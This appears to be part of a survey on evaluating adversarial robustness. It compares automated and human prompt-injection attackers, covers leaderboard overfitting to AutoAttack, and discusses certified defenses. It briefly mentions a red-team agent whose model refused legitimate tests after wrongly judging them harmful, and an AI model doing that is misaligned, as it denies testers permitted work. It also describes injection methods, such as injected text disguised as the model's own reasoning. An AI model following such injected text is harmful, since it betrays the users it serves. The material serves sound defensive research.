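Automated attackers have since improved relative to human ones. For prompt injection in scenarios that someone else has set up, the best automated attacker now does better than people did in the largest published comparison.

That attacker is GPT-Red, which OpenAI built from GPT-5.5. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026, *GPT-Red*) trained it by self-play. The attacker earned rewards for successful injections, while a varied group of defending models earned rewards for resisting them and finishing their tasks. As the defenders improved, the attacker had to find new attacks. The training used about as much computation as the reinforcement learning for one of OpenAI's main models.

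OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-Red* (2026), reports that GPT-Red succeeded against GPT-5.1 on 84% of scenarios from a public competition, compared with 13% for humans. GPT-Red hadn't trained on these scenarios. GPT-5.5 without the special training given to GPT-Red roughly matched the humans when it had to write one attack without testing it. It did clearly better when it could first test attacks on the defending model, so the special training accounts for only part of GPT-Red's lead.

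The 100% and 13% figures measure different things. The 100% is the share of scenarios that at least one participant broke in the competition run by Nasr and colleagues. Wallace and colleagues describe their figures, including the 13%, as average attack success rates, and an average over many human attacks will be far lower than the share of scenarios broken by the best one. The drop doesn't mean that people got worse at attacking, or even that the models got that much harder to attack.

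*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes in detail the contest that produced the human attacks. The contest's 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models in 41 scenarios, or roughly 500 for each pairing of model and scenario. Many of these attempts were by beginners. Between 0.5% and 8.5% of attempts succeeded, depending on the model, and a small number of skilled people had a large influence on the results. The number of successes kept rising in step with the number of attempts, so people hadn't run out of working attacks when the contest ended. The search program of Nasr and colleagues, by comparison, usually stopped improving after 100 to 200 queries.

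GPT-Red's lead is too large for averaging to explain entirely, and GPT-Red seems to do more than reuse known attacks. An early version found that a model may obey injected text written to resemble its own private reasoning, apparently because the model mistakes the text for its own earlier conclusions. Wallace and colleagues say this attack was new, although another team discovered it independently at about the same time. The attack worked more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.1. In another training run, with nine defending models, attacks that succeeded against one model often failed against the others. The attacker had learned to look for weaknesses in the particular model it was attacking, which is much of what people mean by an adaptive attack.

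Kurakin and colleagues at Google DeepMind got further by using many attackers at once. Their system runs eight teams of two agents. Each agent may test 20 injections, and the agents share notes and a list of the best attempts so far. Each of the 100 test scenarios specifies a random, harmless action unrelated to the user's request, and an attack succeeds if the defending model takes that action with almost exactly the right details.

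Within the first 150 attempts, four attacking models broke these shares of the scenarios:

| Attacking model | Against Gemini 3.8 Flash | Against Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 24% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 23% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 27% | 0% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 66% | 13% |

When Gemini 4 Argon attacked itself with the full 320 attempts, it succeeded in 34% of the scenarios. A test that used only the three Flash models as attackers and stopped at 150 attempts would have found no successful attacks. Kurakin and colleagues found that the stronger attacker focused sooner on promising ideas and was better at making the unwanted action look like a necessary step in the user's task.

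The researchers contrast this with human attacks, which they describe as close to saturation. Attacks collected in the public competition now succeed less than 1% of the time on recent Gemini models. But those attacks are old, and the study had no people attacking the new models. Its harmless goals may also be easier to achieve than the harmful ones in the competition. The researchers had also switched off the protections that normally surround Gemini. When they left these on for an older model and attacked it in 80 scenarios from another benchmark, a version of their system succeeded in six and an earlier automated attack succeeded in two.

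### Where people may still be ahead

Wallace and colleagues state in a footnote that GPT-Red isn't universally better than human red teamers. It has had less training on jailbreaks, image-based attacks and multi-turn attacks. The human red teamers' big lead in the 2024 study was on multi-turn jailbreaks, so GPT-Red's win on prompt injection doesn't overturn that result.

A smaller experiment from October 2026 had people and language models reword statements to fool a classifier that detects lies. *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models* (2026) scores the classifier by how often it ranks a random pair of statements, one true and one false, in the right order, where guessing gives 0.5. The score was 0.77 after the language models' changes and 0.59 after the humans' changes, so the humans were more effective, but they needed 46% more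 attempts to reach their best result. The language models were good at making lies look true but almost always failed to make true statements look like lies. However, these language models were asked to paraphrase and were very different from GPT-Red.

*AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) compares random search with combinations chosen under expert guidance as ways to find jailbreaks that work across a whole category of harmful requests. Expert guidance found ten such jailbreaks for biological topics on Grok 4.3. Neither method found any, in any category, on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. Human guidance can evidently help against a weaker model, but here it made no difference on the two strongest.

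Computation and access also limit automated attackers. *Agent Against Agent* (2026), which proposes an attacker that needs less computation, points out that GPT-Red takes about as much as fine-tuning a leading model. OpenAI also keeps GPT-Red in-house, so outside researchers can't use it to test a new defense. Ordinary models sometimes refuse to carry out attacks. Help Net Security's *AI red teaming agents change how LLMs get tested* quotes a developer whose attack agent had declined legitimate tests because the underlying model classified the goal as harmful. Nobody had formally compared that agent with expert humans either.

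Companies are still paying for human attackers. OpenAI says it will use GPT-Red alongside human testing. Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, reported that Gray Swan, which ran the competition with 464 participants and $40,000 in prizes, relaunched its contest in October 2026 with $300,000. One reason to keep paying people is that a success rate doesn't measure how varied the attacks are. *AutoPI* (2026) argues that a good attacker should find substantially different attacks, because defenders need them for training, and that most automated attackers aren't built to do this.

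The prompt-injection contests also leave out work at which people may have an advantage. In all of them, the organizers chose in advance the system, the attacker's goal and the exact place where the attacker's text would go, all of which a real attacker has to work out first. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that humans may think of scenarios and classes of attack that GPT-Red never produces, and a test with fixed scenarios does not measure that ability.

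## What happens to defenses when one automated attacker becomes the standard?

Testing every defense against the same automated attacker makes defenses comparable, but teams can overfit to that attacker, even unintentionally, by scoring well against it without a matching gain against others. AutoAttack has been the standard attacker for image classifiers since 2020, and *Claudini* proposes an attack agent for a similar role. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) built *RobustBench*, the main public leaderboard, around AutoAttack and warned from the start of "overadaptation" to it.

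### Four routes to overfitting

The most direct way to defend against a standard attacker is to train a model on the attacker's outputs, but the model may then learn to resist those particular inputs and little else. Nasr and colleagues draw this lesson from image classifiers, where training on a fixed set of precomputed attacks soon failed against attackers who adapted. Adversarial training has worked better when it runs the attack inside the training loop, so the model always trains on new examples aimed at its current weights. Even then, the model becomes robust only to the kinds of alteration used in training.

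A team can also overfit a defense to AutoAttack by tuning the defense until its score rises. AutoAttack is convenient for this because it is free and needs no adjustment. Suppose a defense has a threshold, and its developers try 20 values, run AutoAttack after each, and keep the value with the highest score. That value may make the model harder to fool, or it may only make the attack's gradients less useful, and the developers can't tell which from the score.

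Selection can inflate scores even without any tuning. If fifty teams each build one defense and test it once, but only those with high scores publish, the published scores will be too high on average.

The last route is to exploit a blind spot in the standard attack on purpose. According to *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021), simple detectors catch nearly all the images AutoAttack alters at the usual perturbation limit. Against a defense with such a detector, other existing attacks do better than AutoAttack. A developer seeking an impressive result could therefore add a detector and report only the AutoAttack score. Intent to mislead is hard to prove, though. The k-winners-take-all developers masked gradients deliberately, but they said so openly and believed it was a real defense.

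### What selection does on its own

Suppose fifty defenses all have a true robust accuracy of 30%, and the standard attack overstates each one by a random amount. The errors are independent and exponentially distributed with an average of 5 points, so small errors are common and large ones are rare. The average score is then 35%, but the expected top score is much higher:

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{top score}] = 30 + 5\left(1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{3} + \dots + \tfrac{1}{50}\right) \approx 30 + 5 \times 4.5 = 52.5$$

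The sum comes from ordering the fifty errors by size. On average, the smallest is 5/50 of a point, the next is larger by 5/49, and so on up to the largest, which exceeds the second largest by 5 points.

The highest-scoring defense appears 17.5 points more robust than the average defense but is actually no better. If only the ten highest-scoring defenses are published, their average score is about 42.9%, so the literature overstates robustness by almost 13 points even though the attack is off by only 5 points on average. The expected top score also rises with the number of defenses tested, reaching 55.9% with 100, so a plot of the top score over time would show steady progress even if defenses had not improved.

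The winner would score 35% on average against a second attack with unrelated errors. A large drop in a top-ranked defense's score therefore doesn't prove that anyone tuned the defense to the test, let alone cheated.

Real errors are less evenly spread than in this example. AutoAttack measures the robustness of ordinary adversarially trained models quite accurately but greatly overestimates it for a few unusual designs. Ranking by score therefore tends to move those designs to the top.

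### Gains that vanish under a different attack

A defense has overfitted to the standard attack if it improves a model's score under that attack but not under another. Evaluators can check this by testing the model with and without the defense under both attacks. A lower score under a stronger attack doesn't by itself show overfitting, because the first test may have been weak.

In *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022) re-evaluated nine defenses that use extra computation on each image they classify, either to clean the image or to adjust the model. These defenses need between 2 and 518 times the computation of the model they protect. All nine original papers had overstated robust accuracy, and for four defenses the new figure was less than half the old one. One defense's robust accuracy fell from 51.0% to 3.7%. Another's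 fell from 69.7% to 33.7%, which is still much better than an undefended model's 0% but well below what adversarial training achieves.

Another four defenses protected models that were already robust. The routine test in the table makes altered images on the base model and then tries them on the defended one:

| Defense | Base model alone | Defended, routine test | Defended, best attack |
|---|---|---|---|
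| Extra layer that solves a differential equation | 53.9% | 60.9% | 52.2% |
| Altering the image to raise the loss for every class at once | 63.0% | 65.9% | 61.0% |
| Cleaning guided by a detector of altered images | 49.3% | 56.0% | 43.8% |
| Cleaning guided by comparing views of the image | 59.4% | 67.0% | 58.4% |

Each defense appears to help by 3 to 8 points under the routine test but does slightly worse than no defense under the best attack. The loss of a point or two could be noise, though the gain has clearly disappeared.

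In the first and last rows, the routine test failed because AutoAttack returns the original photograph by default when it can't fool a model on an image. If the base model resists AutoAttack on 54 of 100 images, the tester carries 54 unaltered photographs over to the defended model, which gets most of them right. For the first defense, Croce, Gowal and colleagues instead used an attack that returns its best altered image even when it fails, and accuracy fell from 60.9% to 52.2%. The last defense's developers had reported higher accuracy against AutoAttack, a suite of attacks (67.8%), than against a single older attack (63.8%), which was a warning sign.

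AutoAttack wasn't designed for defenses of this type, so these two rows are better evidence of a standard tool being misused than of defenses being shaped to beat it. The ninth defense is a clearer example of the latter. It alters each image to make the classifier more confident in the label it already predicts. Apart from rounding errors, this can't change any predicted label, so the defended model makes the same mistakes as before. Its reported accuracy under attack was nonetheless 79.2%. The high confidence leaves gradient attacks almost no slope to follow, and it also hinders Square Attack, which relies on the model's scores. RayS, which uses only the predicted label, reduced accuracy to 66.6% both with and without the defense, so the apparent gain came entirely from the choice of attackers.

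The best attack differed from one defense to the next, but the main parts of these attacks all came from earlier work. A search over known parts can therefore help find the best attack for a given defense.

### The leaderboard and its rules

RobustBench tries to exclude defenses whose robustness AutoAttack can't measure. Under the current instructions by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, models must have gradients that are generally nonzero, always give the same output for the same input, and run no optimization loop while classifying. The rules in the original paper also require a public description and the trained weights, so that the organizers can run AutoAttack themselves.

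An entry doesn't need to survive a tailored attack. The organizers welcome such evaluations, especially where AutoAttack gives a warning, and anyone who finds a lower accuracy can submit it. The warning appears when Square Attack, which uses no gradients, lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 points after the gradient attacks. The organizers added it after k-winners-take-all, where accuracy fell from 18.50% to 7.40% when Square Attack was run from 30 starting points instead of one.

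The leaderboard gives both the AutoAttack score and the lowest accuracy anyone has submitted, and ranks entries by the lower figure. As of April 2026, RobustBench listed 99 models for small photographs in ten classes, including one undefended model. Several entries add a component to another model on the list, which allows the same comparison as before. The last row comes from RobustBench's separate list for photographs in 100 classes:

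| Added component | Base model | AutoAttack score | Lowest known accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse, on the top-ranked model | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| MeanSparse, on another model | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| Differential-equation layer | 66.56% | 71.28% | 64.20% |
| MeanSparse, 100 classes | 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% |

MeanSparse, published in 2024, reduces small variations in the internal features of a model that has already been trained. The attack that undid its gains combined AutoAttack's improved version of PGD with backward-pass substitution, a technique from 2018. AutoAttack's warning appears on the entry with the differential-equation layer but not on any of the three MeanSparse entries.

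These are the best recent examples of overfitting on a leaderboard, because each component raised the AutoAttack score without making the model more robust. They don't show whether the developers tuned their component against AutoAttack or had an idea that happened to suit its blind spot. We also don't know how many similar ideas scored badly and were never published.

If RobustBench ranked by AutoAttack alone, the three ten-class entries in the table would be first, third and fifth. Selecting for high scores would put overstated ones near the top, but other researchers also have the most reason to look for errors there. For 83 of the 99 models, the two figures are identical, which may mean that a tailored attack failed or that nobody submitted one. For another twelve, the figures differ by less than 0.4 points, and eleven of the lower figures come from the developers' own slightly extended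 version of AutoAttack.

Still, there is no sign that all of the leaderboard's reported robustness is false. The best entries are mostly variants of adversarial training, for which AutoAttack has held up well. But AutoAttack's dominance may have narrowed the range of defenses that researchers develop. Croce, Gowal and colleagues worry that the leaderboard's entry restrictions "may unnecessarily limit" the development of robust models.

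A standard attacker also determines what counts as an attack. In an example that accompanies the RobustBench software, an undefended model correctly classifies 74.4% of heavily fogged photographs, while three models adversarially trained against small pixel changes correctly classify between 22.0% and 38.8%. A team that watches only the AutoAttack score won't notice this loss. Fog is an unfavorable case for adversarial training, which helps on average across common kinds of image damage.

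### Fixed tests for language models

The drops in robustness are larger for language models and harder to interpret. The reported attack success rate against Meta-SecAlign was 2% on a fixed set of prompt injections. In the same setting, the adaptive search by Nasr and colleagues succeeded 96% of the time. The success rate against two defenses that only add text to the prompt rose from as low as 1% to more than 95%.

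Part of each gap may come from a weak test. Old injections can fail against an undefended model too, especially if its developers have already seen them. This probably explains most of the gap for the two prompt-based defenses, because they involve no training and Nasr and colleagues saw no measurable difference between the kinds of attack that worked with and without them. Meta-SecAlign was trained on adversarial examples, so overfitting to them is plausible. Showing this would require the undefended model's results under both the fixed attacks and the search.

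A weak automated attack should still rank defenses in roughly the right order, so a reversed ranking is harder to explain by weakness alone. In the 2024 study by Li and colleagues, CYGNET did better than a defense called RR against automated attacks but worse against human attackers, who succeeded against CYGNET on 70.4% of requests. In the paper that introduced both defenses, no automated attack on CYGNET succeeded.

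Li and colleagues couldn't run the automated attacks on CYGNET because it was closed, so they quoted its developers' figures and warned against comparing them directly with the human results. Only the human attackers could use several turns, so CYGNET may have been relatively weak against conversations rather than overfitted to particular programs. Successful human attacks also took slightly longer on CYGNET, averaging 16.5 minutes versus 13.9 for RR. The study deliberately left out defenses optimized against a particular attack, so the ranking reversed even among defenses meant to be general. The reversal shows that automated scores can mislead, but overfitting is only one possible reason.

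### Would agents escape the problem?

An attack agent used as the standard would be harder to overfit to than AutoAttack because it writes new code for each defense, leaving no fixed set of outputs to train on and no fixed loss to mask. For example, an agent that detected a gradient full of zeros might have added backward-pass substitution to the attack on MeanSparse without being instructed to.

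Selecting defenses by their results against the agent would still favor those whose robustness it overestimates. Developers could also still tune their defenses against the agent. Even at the highest cost in the AutoAdvExBench preprint, a team could test 100 variants for $374 and keep one that survived. Agents also give different results from run to run. If an agent breaks a weak defense in 60% of runs, a developer who runs it five times has a 92% chance of seeing at least one failed attack, and might report only that one.

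Agents may also share blind spots. In the preprint by Carlini and colleagues, no model broke any of the 16 defenses written in TensorFlow 1, an old software library. The five models in the main comparison came from two companies and completed 5, 3, 3, 6 and 11 attacks on the 51 real defenses. If their successes had been independent and spread evenly over the defenses, the chance that a given defense survived all five would have been

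$$\frac{46}{51}\cdot\frac{48}{51}\cdot\frac{48}{51}\cdot\frac{45}{51}\cdot\frac{40}{51} \approx 0.55$$

Together they should then have broken about seven of the 16. The chance of breaking none would have been $0.55^{16}$, or less than one in 10,000. The failures shared a cause, the models' trouble with the old library.

On a leaderboard run by those agents, all 16 defenses would have looked robust whether or not they were. A developer could make a defense look robust in the same way, either deliberately by writing awkward code or accidentally by never updating it. A person who can't get a defense to run knows that they haven't tested it, but an automated pipeline that records only whether the attack succeeded would count the defense as robust.

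This gap dates from early 2025 and has probably narrowed as models have become better at programming. But agents from different companies are trained on much the same public code and papers, so whatever is rare in that material is likely to be hard for all of them.

### Which remedies would help?

Keeping the standard attacker secret would prevent training on its outputs. It would also make tuning difficult, as long as developers could submit only a few versions and saw only the final scores. Nasr and colleagues write that automated attacks "should not be treated as a target for defenses", and secrecy would help enforce that. But it wouldn't reduce the effect of selection. If a secret attacker with the errors in the earlier example tested each of the fifty defenses once, the expected top score would still be 52.5%. Secrecy would also prevent outsiders from checking the results or learning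 from them.

Regularly updating the standard attack would make it less useful to tune defenses against old versions. In 2020 RobustBench's organizers promised to adopt a new standard attack if one consistently did better with similar compute and needed no adjustment. Six years later the standard is still AutoAttack. Each change makes earlier scores incomparable with new ones unless someone reruns the tests, which RobustBench can do for the many models whose weights it has stored. The models underlying agents change every few months anyway, so keeping results comparable would be harder than updating the attack.

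Testing each defense with several attackers and counting the lowest score helps only to the extent that the attackers make different errors. In the example with fifty defenses, two attackers with independent errors would reduce the expected top score from 52.5% to about 41.2%, and three would reduce it to 37.5%. If the attackers all make the same errors, it stays at 52.5%. The TensorFlow result suggests that adding a second language model may help less than hoped, though models have different strengths. Sonnet 3.5 broke 18 of the 24 teaching versions in AutoAdvExBench and Sonnet 3.7 broke 13, but Sonnet 3.7 did better on real code.

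Pairing an agent with a different kind of program, such as a search over known attack components, may be more useful. MixedNUTS, sixth on the ten-class leaderboard, took a similar approach by running Adaptive AutoAttack on its own defense. Accuracy fell only from 70.08% under AutoAttack to 69.71%, which is more reassuring than the AutoAttack score alone.

Requiring clean code would reduce the advantage that defenses gain from awkward software. Sonnet 3.5 did much better on the teaching versions than on real code, but the two sets contain different defenses, so code quality may not explain the whole difference. A rewritten defense may also behave differently from the original, as the changing releases of Sabre showed. Developers could supply a clean version and a check that it gives the same outputs as the original on the same images. An agent's failure would then count only if the agent had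 first reproduced those outputs. For defenses of language models, Nasr and colleagues similarly ask for simple releases that people can easily query and analyze.

The most direct way to address selection is to have experts test the top entries. In the example, one independent test would lower the winner's score from 52.5% to 35% on average. The runner-up, with an expected score of 47.5%, would then take first place untested, so the experts would have to continue down the list until the leader was a defense they had already tested.

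Getting anyone to do this is difficult. RobustML, an earlier site, relied entirely on outside researchers to test the defenses it listed, and according to Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, they didn't test them often enough. A leaderboard could withhold first place from any defense until someone other than its developers had tried a tailored attack. This would give the developers a reason to find an attacker. The attack might not take long, since the MeanSparse correction needed only two techniques that were already public.

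## What does it prove when an automated attack fails?

When an attacker fails to break a defense, either the defense is robust or the attack was too weak. To find out which, testers need a proof that no attack can succeed, or at least some measure of how good the attacker is.

Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, write the robust accuracy of a model $f$ as a probability:

$$\mathrm{Acc}(f,\varepsilon)=\Pr\big[f(X)=Y\ \text{ and }\ f(x')=f(X)\ \text{ for all } x' \text{ with } d(X,x')\le\varepsilon\big]$$

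Here $X$ is a random input, $Y$ is its true label, $d$ measures the size of the alteration and $\varepsilon$ is the limit on that size. The words "for all" make this a worst-case measure, so an image doesn't count as robust if one alteration succeeds, even if a billion others fail.

A certificate is a proof that no alteration within the limit changes the model's output on a given input. In a set of test images, let $C$ be those the model gets right and for which someone has a certificate, $R$ those that are truly robust, and $A$ those the model still gets right after an attack. Every image in $C$ is in $R$, because the proof covers all permitted alterations. Every image in $R$ is in $A$, because an attack can't find an adversarial example that doesn't exist. So

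$$|C|\le|R|\le|A|$$

and certified accuracy is at most robust accuracy, which is at most accuracy under attack.

Suppose a model classifies 850 of 1,000 images correctly. One attack breaks 300 of these and another breaks 250, with 150 in common, so together they break 300 + 250 − 150 = 400. That leaves 450 images, and robust accuracy is at most 45%. If a verifier then certifies 200 of the 450, the images divide up like this:

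| Status | Images |
|---|---|
| Wrong without any alteration | 150 |
| Broken by at least one attack | 400 |
| Certified | 200 |
| Undecided | 250 |

Robust accuracy on these images is between 20% and 45%. A third attack could move some of the 250 undecided images into the "broken" row, but it couldn't move any broken images out. More attacks can therefore only lower the upper bound, while better certificates can only raise the lower bound. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) also reports accuracy under attack as an upper bound on what complete verification could certify.

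The bounds hold exactly for the 1,000 images tested, but sampling error gives the 45% a margin of about 3 points either way on other images. Running more attacks doesn't shrink this margin. That requires testing more images, which won't make up for a weak attack. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) lists one model with 32.6% certified accuracy and 32.3% accuracy under AutoAttack. This would be impossible if both figures came from the same images, but the certified figure comes from only the first 500 test images, where the margin is about 4 points.

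### Certificates from verification

A verifier looks for the smallest lead that the true class $y$ has over any other class, anywhere in the set $B$ of permitted alterations:

$$m(x)=\min_{x'\in B}\ \min_{i\ne y}\big(f(x')_y-f(x')_i\big)$$

where $f(x')_i$ is the model's score for class $i$. If $m(x)$ is positive, the image has a certificate. A complete verifier computes this minimum exactly, and if it isn't positive, the verifier returns an adversarial example. It is therefore also an automated attacker, and an unusual one, because it covers every permitted alteration. If it runs to the end and finds nothing, its failure is a proof.

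An exact verifier may take too long to finish, because exact verification is NP-complete for common types of network and, in the worst case, the time grows exponentially with the size of the network. Incomplete verifiers save time by computing a lower bound on $m(x)$. If the bound is positive, the image is certified. Otherwise, the result is inconclusive.

The method that needs the least computation tracks only the range of each number in the network. Suppose a pixel value may be anywhere from 110 to 126 and the lead is $5+a-b$, where $a$ and $b$ are internal values that both equal the pixel value. The true lead is always 5, but the method treats $a$ and $b$ as unrelated, so its worst case is 5 + 110 − 126 = −11, and it can't certify the image. Splitting the range in half and treating each half separately improves the worst case to −3. With four pieces it is 5 + 110 − 114 = 1, which is enough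 to certify the image. Splitting until the bounds are good enough is called branch and bound. If twenty pixels each needed four pieces, there would be about a trillion combinations to check. Real verifiers use tighter bounds and usually split at the bends in the activation functions, but the number of combinations can still grow just as quickly.

Training the network with verification in mind helps a great deal. De Palma did this for small colour photographs, with the attacker allowed to change each colour value by the usual maximum of 8 steps. The resulting networks averaged 36.4% accuracy under AutoAttack and 35.1% certified accuracy, so hardly any images were left undecided. But they classified only 55.2% of unaltered images correctly. A network with the same architecture and ordinary adversarial training classified 78.2% of unaltered images correctly and 41.6% under attack, but the verifier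 certified none of the first 500 images, even with up to ten minutes for each.

The verifier produced that 0% because it ran out of time, so the figure doesn't show that the second network is fragile. A failed proof is no better evidence of weakness than a failed attack is of strength. We can prove only that the network's robust accuracy lies between 0% and about 42%. Brau and colleagues report that the most robust models for these photographs reach about 74% under attack, but those models have no certificates at that level either.

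Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that α,β-CROWN came first in the annual competition for verification tools, but they still call neural network verification an open problem. A tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample, gets none for giving up and loses 150 for a wrong answer, so guessing raises its expected score only if more than 15 in 16 guesses are right. In 2025, α,β-CROWN proved 125 of the 200 properties in a set about vision transformers (62.5%), according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025). It found no counterexamples, so it left the other 75 open.

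Another option is to build a network whose scores can't change faster than a known rate $L$ as the input moves. The lead divided by $L\sqrt{2}$ is then a certified radius, and computing it takes a single run of the network. Brau and colleagues show why the known rate matters. On one photograph, an ordinary network had a lead of 10.2 and lost all of it within a distance of 0.07, while a network with a bounded rate had a certified radius of 0.24. (Distance here is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, with pixel values between 0 and 1.)

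Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) scaled such networks to two billion parameters in *LipNeXt*. On ImageNet, a standard set of larger photographs, they certified 41.2% of images at a radius of 0.14 and 22.4% at a radius of 1, using a separately trained model for each radius.

### Certificates from random noise

Randomized smoothing works with any classifier. It adds random noise to the image many times, classifies each noisy copy and takes a majority vote. A small alteration to the image can shift the vote only so far. If the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$, the winning class gets a share $p_a$ of the votes and the runner-up gets $p_b$, then no alteration smaller than

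$$r=\frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_a)-\Phi^{-1}(p_b)\big)$$

can change the winner. $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. With $\sigma=0.5$, a vote of 90% to 10% gives a radius of 0.64 and a vote of 99% to 1% gives 1.16.

The tester estimates these shares from a finite number of votes, so the guarantee is probabilistic. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues, 2025) used 10,000 noisy copies per image and allowed a 0.1% chance of a false certificate. Even if all 10,000 votes agree, the tester can conclude only that the true share is at least 99.93%, which limits the certified radius to 1.6 when $\sigma$ is 0.5.

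Their method cleans each noisy copy with an image-generating model before classifying it. On ImageNet it certified 74% of images at a radius of 0.5, 64% at 1 and 29% at 3. These figures are much higher than those of Hu and colleagues, but they come from only 100 images, so the 64% has a margin of error of about 9 points.

Hu and colleagues object that even a 0.1% chance of error makes smoothing unsuitable where security is critical. That seems too strict, since allowing only one error in a million would reduce the largest radius in the example from 1.6 to about 1.5. Their other objection, that smoothing takes too much computation, is harder to answer. It needs thousands of runs of the model per image, which is why testers use so few images.

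### What a certificate doesn't cover

A certificate holds only for the alterations in its threat model. Changing all 3,072 values of a small photograph by 8 steps moves the image a distance of 1.74, so a certificate with a radius of 1 doesn't cover every change within the usual 8-step limit. A certificate for changes of up to 8 steps per value, in turn, doesn't cover changing a single value by 60 steps, even though that moves the image only 0.24. Neither kind would normally cover rotating the picture. A certificate also guarantees only that the model's answer stays the same, even if that answer is wrong, which is why certified accuracy counts only images the model classifies correctly.

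The program that issues certificates may have bugs too. Brau and colleagues describe how Tobler, Syeda and Murray got one well-known certifier to certify 98.42% of a set of handwritten digits, although adversarial examples within the certified distance were common. Rounding causes subtler problems, because the proofs concern exact numbers and computers use approximate ones. Earlier verification competitions accepted counterexamples slightly outside the stated limits, so in principle one tool could prove a property, another could refute it, and both could count as correct. Ladner and colleagues tightened that rule in 2026, but say borderline cases can still depend on the software that runs the network.

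Few certificates are available for language models. Attention, their core mechanism, has no limit on how fast its output can change as its input changes, and Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certificates comparable to those for image networks. Some text classifiers do have certificates, which cover a certain number of character or word edits. A certificate for two edits might cover a typo but not an injected paragraph.

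Proving that a defense is secure requires precise definitions of the permitted inputs and of failure. Rando, Zhang and colleagues point out in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (2025) that attackers of language models may usually type anything, and that "harmful" has no formal definition. They conclude that no existing kind of defense allows a formal analysis of its security. A narrower attack goal, such as making the model print a chosen word, would at least give failure a precise definition.

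For language models, the lower bound on robustness is usually zero, and nearly all the evidence comes from attacks. Testers report how often these attacks succeed, and the strongest possible attacker would succeed at least as often as the one tested.

### How much a failed attack is worth

A failed attack is evidence that a defense is robust, meaning that no permitted attack can push its performance below the claimed level. The strength of that evidence depends on the attacker's power, which is the probability of breaking a breakable defense. Suppose 100 of 1,000 new defenses are robust and the attacker's power is 0.37, an illustrative figure taken from the share of real defenses that the best agents broke in AutoAdvExBench. The attacker would break 333 of the other 900 defenses. The 667 survivors would include all 100 robust defenses, so a survivor would have a 15% chance of being robust,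 up from 10%.

In general, if $q$ is the probability that a defense is robust before the test and $w$ is the attack power, then

$$P(\text{robust}\mid\text{attack fails})=\frac{q}{q+(1-q)(1-w)}$$

| Attack power | Starting from 1% | Starting from 10% | Starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.37 | 2% | 15% | 61% |
| 0.90 | 9% | 53% | 91% |
| 0.99 | 50% | 92% | 99% |

How much a failed attack proves depends as much on the prior probability that the defense is robust as on the attacker. Most published defenses that experts examined closely turned out to be breakable, so a prior of 10% may even be too high. With that prior, if an attacker misses one in ten breakable defenses, a defense that survives it is about as likely to be breakable as robust.

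The formula assumes that the attacker never reports breaking a defense that is actually robust. This is easy to ensure for images, because the tester can check that each altered image is within the limit and run the model on it again. The assumption is less safe for language models. Rando and colleagues note that many automated judges count any reply that isn't a refusal as a success, even if it is harmless.

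What a failed attack proves also depends on whether the attacker fails at random or always fails on the same defenses. If it has a 37% chance of breaking any breakable defense, independently on each run, five runs raise that chance to 90%. If it always breaks the same 37% of breakable defenses and never the others, repeated runs add nothing. A benchmark that ran each attacker once would give both about the same score.

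The developers' own tests of the twelve language-model defenses that Nasr and colleagues attacked are an example of low power. For most of these defenses, passing those tests was almost no evidence of robustness.

### Measuring power with planted weaknesses

To estimate an attacker's power, a tester needs defenses that are known to be breakable, and one way to get them is to plant a weakness. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, do this separately for each test image. They generate random alterations, some well within the permitted limit and some exactly at it, and run them through every layer of the defended network except the last. Then they train a new last layer to output 0 for the smaller alterations and 1 for the larger ones. If it separates the two groups perfectly, every alteration at the limit is an adversarial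 example for the new classifier, and a good attack should find one. The attack's score is the share of images on which it succeeds, and the pass mark is 0.95.

Zimmermann and colleagues applied this test to the original evaluations of thirteen published defenses, and eleven evaluations failed. All thirteen defenses turned out to be breakable, including two that had not been broken before. On one of those two, by Sarkar and colleagues, the attack found the planted example only 4% of the time. Zimmermann and colleagues found in the code that some of the network's internal statistics kept changing during the attack. After they froze these statistics and raised the number of attack steps from 20 to 75, the attack found the planted example every time. The same attack reduced the real defense's robust accuracy from 60.15% to 1% or less.

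The other, by Yang and colleagues, used a detector. An attack on a detector has to pass two versions of the test. In one it must find an example the detector accepts, and in the other an example the detector rejects. An attack that ignores the detector might pass one by chance but is unlikely to pass both. The original attack scored 0.26 and 0.63. A new attack that imitated the internal values of a normal image scored 0.99 and reduced the real defense's robust accuracy from 99% to below 12%.

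A faulty evaluation can still pass the test. One passed because its attack worked properly but aimed away from the model's own prediction instead of the true label, so on some images it corrected the model's mistakes. The test couldn't reveal this because the new classifier is always right on the unaltered image. Another passed because the test was so easy that random alterations succeeded more than 75% of the time. Zimmermann and colleagues therefore recommend starting with a hard version, easing it until the attack passes, and then checking that random alterations do much worse. Four of the improved attacks failed the test but still broke the real defense, so failing doesn't prove that an attack is useless.

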